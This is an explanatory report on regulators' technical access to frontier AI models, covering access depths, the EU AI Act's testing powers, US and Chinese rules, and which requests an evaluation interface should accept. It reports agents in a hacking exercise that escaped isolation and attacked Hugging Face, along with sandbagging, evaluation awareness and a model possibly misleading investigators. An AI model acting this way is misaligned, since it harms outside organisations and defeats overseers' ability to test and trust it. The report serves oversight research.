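# Standardized interfaces for regulators to query frontier AI models directly

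## How governments test frontier models today

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The company that develops one, its provider, usually keeps the model on its own servers and gives customers remote access. A government that wants to know whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid therefore needs the provider to grant it access. An evaluation interface is the technical connection through which a regulator, or an expert it appoints, sends requests to the model and receives results. A law could require every provider to maintain such a connection, built to a common standard, so that the regulator would not have to negotiate separately for each model. Most government testing today relies instead on voluntary agreements with companies.

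### From a request to a reply

Outside testers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. Each request contains text and a few settings. The provider's server checks which account sent the request and whether that account is within its rate limit, a cap on how much text it can send and receive per minute. The server then combines the text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users of a finished product normally don't see. A filter, often a smaller model trained to spot dangerous requests, may then block the request. If the provider runs several models, or several configurations of one model, a router sends the request to one of them.

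The model then processes the text using its weights, the numbers learned in training that define it. It breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Sampling settings such as temperature control the choice. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. A second filter may screen the reply before the customer sees it. Providers arrange these components in different ways and change them often, sometimes without changing the weights.

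A tester cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model was trained to decline or a filter blocked the prompt before the model processed it. These safeguards matter a good deal to a regulator, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a commercial product can mask the most a model is able to do. It adds that rate limits can leave a tester with too few results for a statistically significant finding.

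The opposite mistake is to test the bare model and treat the result as the risk of the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. A regulator needs to know what the weights can do, in case a thief copies them or a user finds a way past the filters. It also needs to know what the public can get out of the product in ordinary use, which depends on every layer of the system. A test of one configuration is weak evidence about the other.

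### Three depths of access

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of the model's internal workings the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some internal values. White-box access shows all of them and lets the tester alter the model.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much virology a model has learned. She sets a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C and asks for a single letter. The model replies "A". (The figures that follow are invented for illustration.)

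A tester with black-box access sees little besides the model's wrong answer. She can ask the question again, and the model will sometimes answer "C" if the sampling settings allow it.

With grey-box access she also receives log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token. These are −0.60 for A and −0.92 for C, which correspond to probabilities of 55 per cent and 40 per cent. The model came close to the right answer, and a slightly better prompt might produce it. To estimate these probabilities to within five percentage points from replies alone, she would have to ask the question about 370 times, at a setting that doesn't distort them.

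With white-box access, she can look at the activations, the intermediate values the model computed while producing "A". If she has trained a small classifier (a probe) on activations from honest and dishonest replies, she can check which kind this one resembles. A match with the dishonest ones would suggest that the model had the right answer and withheld it. She can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would have changed the output. Another option is to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on other virology questions and then repeat her own. If C rises to 95 per cent after training that never mentioned the relevant fact, the knowledge was probably already in the weights.

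Deeper access to a model exposes more of the provider's secrets, so it matters how much each level of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for lie detection on four large language models. They gave a probe the reply text, then the word probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one from the output inward. Adding the first of these layers helped most. Deeper layers added little, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the probe's training data. In a separate task, estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access. The results come from simulated audits, most of them on very small models, but they suggest that a regulator should not simply ask for as much access as it can get.

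Depth of access is also separate from safeguards. A provider can give black-box access to a version of the model with refusals trained out and filters turned off, which for many dangerous-capability tests is more useful than log-probabilities from the public product. Charnock and colleagues combine depth, background information and testing time into three access levels, so that a law or contract could name a level instead of promising "appropriate" access.

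### Testing by agreement

European Union law now lets the European Commission demand access to models, but the two best-known government testers outside the EU depend on companies' consent. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, established in November 2023, examines models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. It has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

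Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is awkward because foreign regulators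 might want to use its test results. CAISSI can test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without an agreement. It has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needs an agreement with the developer to test a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The companies gave this access, which is much better than any customer has, without a court order or statute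 requiring it.

As The Next Web reported at the time, companies can also leave the arrangement whenever they like, and the centre can neither compel disclosure nor block a release. A company that suspected its new model was dangerous could lawfully release it without the evaluation. Companies stay mainly because they prefer voluntary testing to the legislation that might replace it, so the centre has leverage only as long as legislation looks likely.

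The centre's own position is also insecure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, added that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials now report informally to a White House office. Outsiders currently see little of what the centre learns from its unusually good access.

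British politicians have begun to debate replacing voluntary cooperation with legal powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government tabled a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's rules. Yet in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his concern that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. The government can hold both positions because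 a power to inspect is different from a duty to test. But Reynolds's worry applies to any country that hosts few frontier developers, because a provider that dislikes the terms of a mandatory interface can keep its model out of that market.

### What the company decides

Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public material under one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues cite this case and note that other reviews have run past 20 working days. Testers with more time can write tests for the particular model, fix the ones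 that break and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one that a second run would have ruled out.

The most complete public record of outside access on a company's terms comes from the investigation of a security breach. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models as agents, programs that work through many steps with software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three researchers access to investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the breach.

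According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

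OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The extra days changed the findings. The researchers started with about 285 transcripts of agents at work and ended with about 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the work.

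The team could not query the main model, an unreleased research model whose copies made up about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The team could therefore read what the agents had written, but could not rerun one in the same situation with a detail changed to see whether it attacked again. The Decoder reported that METR believes a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar episodes. METR was able to interview nine researchers.

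The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking at first interfered with the analysis, and OpenAI switched them off for the investigators. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and covered roughly $400,000 of usage. However, about 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had misled the team about the conduct of agents like itself.

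OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, and it praises OpenAI as forthcoming throughout. There is no reason to doubt either statement. A footnote in the report is more troubling than the redactions. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Any investigator who depends on being invited back will feel some of that pressure, even when the company is cooperative.

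### What a mandatory interface would have to settle

A regulator with a legal right of access would not need an invitation, but someone would have to decide in advance nearly everything that OpenAI and METR worked out as they went along. The law must set out who may demand access, to which models (including unreleased ones), and what happens if a provider refuses. A technical standard must list the requests the interface accepts and specify whether the regulator can switch off filters, read activations or fine-tune a copy of the model. Someone must also set the rate limits and pay for the computing. If the provider keeps the only log of the regulator's queries, it can see what the regulator is looking for, and the regulator may have no record of its own in a dispute.

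Between tests, a provider might also have to send measurements automatically while its model is in public use. The provider might be tempted to serve the regulator a better-behaved model than its customers get, so the regulator needs a way to detect this or, better, proof of which weights produced a given reply. Spies or thieves could also try to exploit any access built for a regulator. It is still undecided who should operate the interface, and whether evaluators working inside the company would learn more than they could through any interface.

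## What the law lets regulators demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require providers to open their models for testing. The Commission's AI Office exercises this power, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), full enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027.

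### When the Commission may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the current text of the provision, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may test a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the documents and information it has already demanded under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes with the most capable models and could do serious damage across the EU, for instance to public health or security. In this case it does not have to demand documents first. The Office can start such an investigation on its own or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

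Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue is optional, but it could help evaluators learn which configurations to ask for. The Commission then sends a request that states its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to give access, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the request must give its purpose, the provider learns roughly what the evaluators are looking for before they send any queries.

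Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could dispute at length whether this wording covers the model's weights. The article also requires the Commission to adopt more detailed rules, which it did in July 2026.

### What an access decision can contain

Those rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and Article 2 matters most for an evaluation interface. Its first paragraph requires the Commission to adopt a decision specifying the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how much traffic the connection can carry in a given time). The Commission can therefore set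 the rate limit in its decision, whereas METR needed OpenAI's consent for a higher one.

The second paragraph deals with depth. Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and it may include:

- APIs and "internal access", a term the regulation does not define
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system state while interacting with the model
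- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

"System state" has no definition either. It would plausibly cover whatever the system holds while handling a request, such as the system prompt, tool settings and perhaps the activations. An evaluator with the right to modify it could remove the system prompt and repeat a question. Employee-level access is the broadest, because some researchers at a frontier company can fine-tune a model or run it without its filters. The list is open-ended, so the Commission can ask for something that is not on it.

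The same paragraph requires providers to remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Which constraints qualify depends on the evaluation's purpose. For example, a filter would impede a test of the bare model but not a test of the product's safeguards. "Other" constraints probably include contractual limits, such as terms of service that forbid hacking.

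The third paragraph lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record its access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The fourth requires the provider to give access, without undue delay, to every element of the model needed for the evaluation. A provider that cannot meet the deadline may request an extension before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether granting it would harm the investigation.

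The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint outside experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. It must take into account any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may also order interim measures before an investigation is complete if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

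### What the regulation leaves open

These powers are wide, but they do not create a standardized interface, because the Commission specifies the means of access separately in each decision. Two providers could therefore build quite different connections. An evaluator would then have to adapt every test to each company's system, and a difference between two models' scores might come partly from the difference between the connections. The Commission could avoid this by using the same specification in every decision, but it is not required to. Article 14 allows it to publish technical specifications only for how information is transmitted and signed, not for which requests a model must accept.

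The regulation also creates no permanent connection. A provider must give access once it receives a decision, and it may have to build the connection within the time limit. Article 14 comes closest to providing for lasting access. Where a provider shares information through an API in real or near-real time, the Commission decides the method and duration, and it may first invite the provider to suggest alternatives. This would suit regular measurements from a model in use, but the provision only governs how such sharing works and does not by itself oblige anyone to share.

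The regulation does not require a provider to prove which model it is serving. If a company connected the evaluators to a more cautious model than the one named in the decision, it would presumably be failing to give the access demanded, and the Commission could fine it if it noticed the substitution. With access to the weights and hosting infrastructure, the Commission could check, but the regulation prescribes no method. It also does not settle who pays for the computing.

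Providers do not always control the machines their models run on, as the software association BSA (2026) pointed out in its comments on the draft. Many sell their models through cloud companies and have no right to open those companies' servers to inspectors. A model with open weights may run on thousands of machines its developer does not know about. BSA asked the Commission to limit the duty to infrastructure the provider owns or controls and to approach hosting companies separately. The final text does not make this distinction, so a decision demanding access to infrastructure could cover servers the provider has no power to open.

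### What companies and supporters asked for

The Commission had published the draft on 12 March 2026 and taken comments for four weeks. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted source code, weights and employee-level access removed from the list. It argued that anyone holding the weights can fine-tune and repurpose a model, which goes far beyond assessing it, and that a controlled API or a secure testing environment would be enough. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, wanted APIs to be the preferred route and any access to a model to be a last resort. Article 92 supports putting model access last in compliance checks, where documents come first, but not in investigations of systemic risk.

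Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argued the opposite for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He cited METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, where METR warned that its set-up could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. BSA is probably right that most evaluations can do without the weights. But an evaluator who suspects sandbagging may need the weights to look inside the model or train it further, and a regulation that prohibited this would fail in the cases where the Commission has most reason to be suspicious. The evaluator could do this work on the provider's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights.

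Another objection was that the benchmark of employee access is "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", as AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, put it in a comment quoted by PPC Land. This is a fair criticism for anyone who wants a common interface, because a company that lets hundreds of researchers work with its weights would start from a different baseline than one that gives almost no one access. The association instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", which would apply equally to both companies but leave more for lawyers to dispute.

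The companies won mostly procedural changes. The European Commission added the condition that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, a looser test than the necessity and proportionality that industry had wanted. It also let providers object to experts and raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The Commission kept the provisions on weights, source code, employee-level access and interim measures. It also kept the power to switch off logs, which both associations opposed and Uuk supported, but changed the draft's "disable and remove" to "disable".

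Supporters also got less than they asked for. As Uuk recommended, experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can end the appointment of any expert who loses independence. But the Commission did not adopt his proposals for longer evaluations of high-risk models or published summaries of the findings. It also did not include an explicit right to test a model both before and after the company adds its safeguards. The absence of that right may matter little, because employee-level access and the rule against impeding constraints already give the Commission good grounds to demand a version without safeguards. The lack of a duty to publish matters more, because the public could remain as poorly informed about compulsory tests as it is about voluntary ones.

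### The first uses of the power

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said publicly that the Commission had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

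OpenAI and Anthropic both received such requests after models from each company had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found those documents insufficient. The AI Office could carry out a compliance evaluation under Article 92 only if the companies' answers to the formal requests, not just the voluntary documents, were insufficient.

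As of early December, the AI Office had sent questions but had not publicly begun testing models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. No public record shows that the Commission has ordered any company to give it access to a model. Staffing may be one constraint. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported in June that few of the Office's staff work on AI safety.

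Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either incident because both happened during testing. Whether they are right could decide how useful the access power is. Their argument rests on the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, so if a research model is not one, the Commission has no right to query it.

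The exemption would cover only part of the Hugging Face breach. The unreleased research model behind most of the attacking agents fits the exemption well. But the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, using it in an internal test would hardly have made it a prototype again. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The issue would then be the company's conduct, not the research model's status. Neither argument has reached a court.

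The Commission could therefore still fine a company for the breaches even if the exemption denied it access to the research model. Losing that access would leave a gap in the EU's oversight before release, when voluntary testing is strongest because the American and British institutes often examine models then. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market suggests that it can act at least shortly before a launch, when a company has finished its research and is preparing to sell. That power is much less useful for a model that a company uses only internally.

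### American proposals

In the United States, the federal testing centre still relies on agreements with companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would make outside scrutiny compulsory but assign most of it to private organisations. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would place more duties on larger developers.

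A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would be entitled to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for this, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict the notes the auditor takes.

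The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Such a company would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would judge whether the company's safety framework is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would have a right of access to unredacted material and the company's systems, and would have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. The right covers models used only internally, so the problem that the research exemption creates in the EU cases would not arise.

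"Systems" presumably includes the models, so a verifier could query them. But the bill does not specify the speed, depth or configuration of that access, and it does not give the Under Secretary direct access. The government would receive a report at least every six months, at the same time as the company. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a final one. The government could therefore suspend a model based on the findings of a contractor hired by the developer, even if no official had ever tested the model.

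Under the American bill, most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and defying a suspension order would cost up to $10 million a day. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the EU's 3 per cent ceiling comes to $600 million. A single violation at $1 million a day would take 600 days to reach that amount. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

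An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to European law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to supply code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a system without complying, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they did. Officials with the weights could run any test on their own machines, where the company could not watch or delay them. But they would have to guard their copy of the valuable weights, and they would still need access to the company's servers to examine the product the public uses.

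### Testing before launch in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials the technical support they need. Neither article expressly gives officials the right to query a model before launch.

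In practice, officials have tested models before approving them. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was putting batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba as part of a mandatory review. The review shows that a government can make testing a routine condition of launch, but it is a poor template for finding dangerous capabilities, because a chatbot can refuse every question about Xi Jinping and still help someone attack a power grid. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the review does not cover internal models, much as the EU Act would exclude them on the lawyers' reading.

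| Law or arrangement | Who may demand access | What they may demand | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Access suited to the evaluation, up to weights and employee-level access | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk; disputed for research models |
| US testing agreements (voluntary) | Nobody; the federal centre negotiates | Whatever the company agrees to | Often before release |
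| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems; the government gets reports | Yearly audits; continuous assessment of the largest developers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The Department of Energy | Code, training data and weights | On request; compliance is a condition of deployment |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | The internet regulator and other authorities | Explanations and technical support; in practice, answers to test questions | During inspections; in practice, before public launch |

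## Which requests the interface should accept

The EU regulation doesn't specify which requests a provider's server must accept, so a common interface would need its own list. A request type belongs on that list if it lets the regulator learn something it couldn't learn from the other types.

### From plain prompts to agent runs

The simplest request is a prompt with sampling settings. The response shows what a member of the public would get, and repeating the request shows how often they would get it. The settings matter because a model that refuses at a temperature of zero may occasionally give dangerous help at a higher one, and an attacker can keep asking. Charnock and colleagues class control over sampling as grey-box access, although it reveals little about the model and an evaluator would want it in nearly every test.

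Businesses that build on a frontier model write their own system prompts, so the same model might power a homework tutor and a chemist's assistant. Evaluators should also be able to write the system prompt, so they can check whether a customer could use it to bypass the model's refusals. They should be able to read and remove the provider's system prompt too, because an instruction there may be the only reason the model doesn't answer a dangerous question.

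Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but providers often show customers only a summary. The full trace can reveal that a model knew an answer and withheld it, or that it suspected a test. Such suspicion, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research said this made Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates hard to interpret. A model can also reach an answer for reasons it never writes down, so a trace with no sign of a problem is weaker evidence than one that shows a problem.

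Log-probabilities are most useful for rare answers, provided that the evaluator can supply a text for the model to score. An interface that returns probabilities only for text the model has just written would not allow this. For example, an evaluator could submit an access code that the model should never reveal. If the log-probabilities of its tokens add up to −6.9, the evaluator learns from that one request that the model would produce that exact text about once in a thousand replies at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The figure covers only that wording, and if the model reasons before answering, it depends on that reasoning.

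The evaluator should also be able to choose to query the model with all safeguards on, with the filters off, or in a "helpful-only" version trained never to refuse. For example, a model might give useful answers to 2 per cent of a set of dangerous requests with all safeguards on, 25 per cent with the filters off and 80 per cent in the helpful-only version. The 2 per cent figure describes the product, while the 80 per cent figure comes closest to what a thief could get from stolen weights. The difference between 2 and 25 per cent depends on the filters, which a company could misconfigure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks for both the fully safeguarded and helpful-only versions.

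Another useful addition is the filter's score for each message, which shows how close a prompt came to getting through. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given these scores to British and American government testers.

A request for an agent run has to specify more than a request for a response to a single prompt. The evaluator must list the tools the model may use, the parts of a network it can reach, the number of steps it may take, and the scaffold, which is the program that feeds the result of each step back to the model. A better scaffold can raise a model's score considerably with no change to the weights. The evaluator could run the tools on her own machines, executing each command the model issued and returning the result. That would keep the interface simple and give every provider's model the same tools. But to test a finished agent product, whose tools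 run on the provider's servers, the interface needs a request that starts the product's own agent and returns a log of everything it did.

### Old, unfinished and internal models

The interface must also let the regulator choose which version of a model to query. Older versions provide a baseline for judging how much more dangerous a new one is. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can show when a capability appeared and whether later safety training removed it or only taught the model not to display it.

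Models that a company uses only internally may be more capable than any it sells, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that they can do damage without being released. An interface could accept an internal model's name as easily as a public one's. Where a law exempts internal models, access depends on the company, and some companies offer it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", which would normally include models that staff can use but customers can't buy.

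At least one copy of each tested model has to stay unchanged so that others can repeat the tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluators' version no longer represents the product. A fixed copy would let a second team rerun a disputed test, and would make it harder for a company to publish only the best of several runs. The provider could store the weights with the filters, system prompt and serving software, and reload them within a few days of a request, instead of keeping every old model running on expensive chips.

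### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate dimensions, since a company may provide a lot of one and little of another. The dimensions affect each other. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because the evaluator needs fewer samples, and a large set of internal documents is of little use to a team with three days to read it. But one dimension can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers) is very hard to find by prompting alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

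The paper matches its three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The code provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and describes three standards for it, but does not specify which kinds of access each standard requires. The matching is the paper's own interpretation and has no official status.

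| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts, full reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Adds log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses and fine-tuning | Adds activations, gradients, custom forms of fine-tuning and direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds sampling settings, tool configurations and detailed test methods | Adds full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and filter thresholds |
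| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

On this reading, the week of access outside evaluators had to Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

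The levels are convenient shorthand but too coarse to serve alone as a legal standard. They barely differ in the time they allow. AL1 is described as providing "minimal" information, yet it includes the design and measured performance of the filters, which the paper elsewhere ranks as substantial disclosure. An evaluator who needs log-probabilities would have to request AL2, which also includes fine-tuning that she may not need and the provider may reasonably resist. A regulator could use the levels as defaults and add or remove individual request types in each decision. It would also have to specify which version of the levels it meant, because they are likely to change with companies' practices, according to the paper.

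Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, that grades how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions. The first of its four levels matches the best current practice, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. An audit with full access to the wrong model would score low on this scale, despite scoring high for access.

### Minimum conditions for evaluators

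Good access is not enough if the company can choose the methods or rewrite the findings. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that includes METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

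SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has described how it applies the standard. It asks for enough access and resources, never accepts payment that depends on its results, and decides its own methods and conclusions. It publishes the configurations it tested and when it had access. If the access was too limited to judge some aspect of a model, its report has to say so. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

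AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording suits almost any test, but an evaluator and a provider can easily disagree about what is sufficient. A list of request types would narrow the disagreement, because the evaluator could specify which request is missing and what she can't conclude without it.

The rules on independence have more serious gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist asks only whether evaluation staff currently work for the provider or its direct competitors, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer was still "No", which was accurate given the question's wording. The EU regulation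 is stricter on this point because the Commission must also consider an expert's recent contracts with AI providers.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. A legal right of access would largely free a regulator's own staff from that pressure, but not an appointed expert who hopes to work privately with the same company later.

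### One request, two providers

A request type is useful for comparisons only if each reply comes with a record of the conditions under which the model produced it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) describes an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. According to NTI, the system includes the model, system prompts, sampling settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards.

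Suppose an evaluator sends the virology question whose correct answer is C to two fictional providers, North and South. She asks both to switch off filters and tools and to answer with a single letter.

| Field | Request | North's record | South's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Current public version | 7c1e… | d90b… |
| System prompt | None | None | None |
| Safeguard settings | Filters off | Filters off | Input filter on |
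| Temperature and seed | 1.0; seed 42 | 1.0; seed 42 | 1.0; seed not supported |
| Tool permissions | None | None | Web search |
| Output | One letter | A | C |
| Log-probabilities | Two likeliest tokens | A −0.60; C −0.92 | Not supported |
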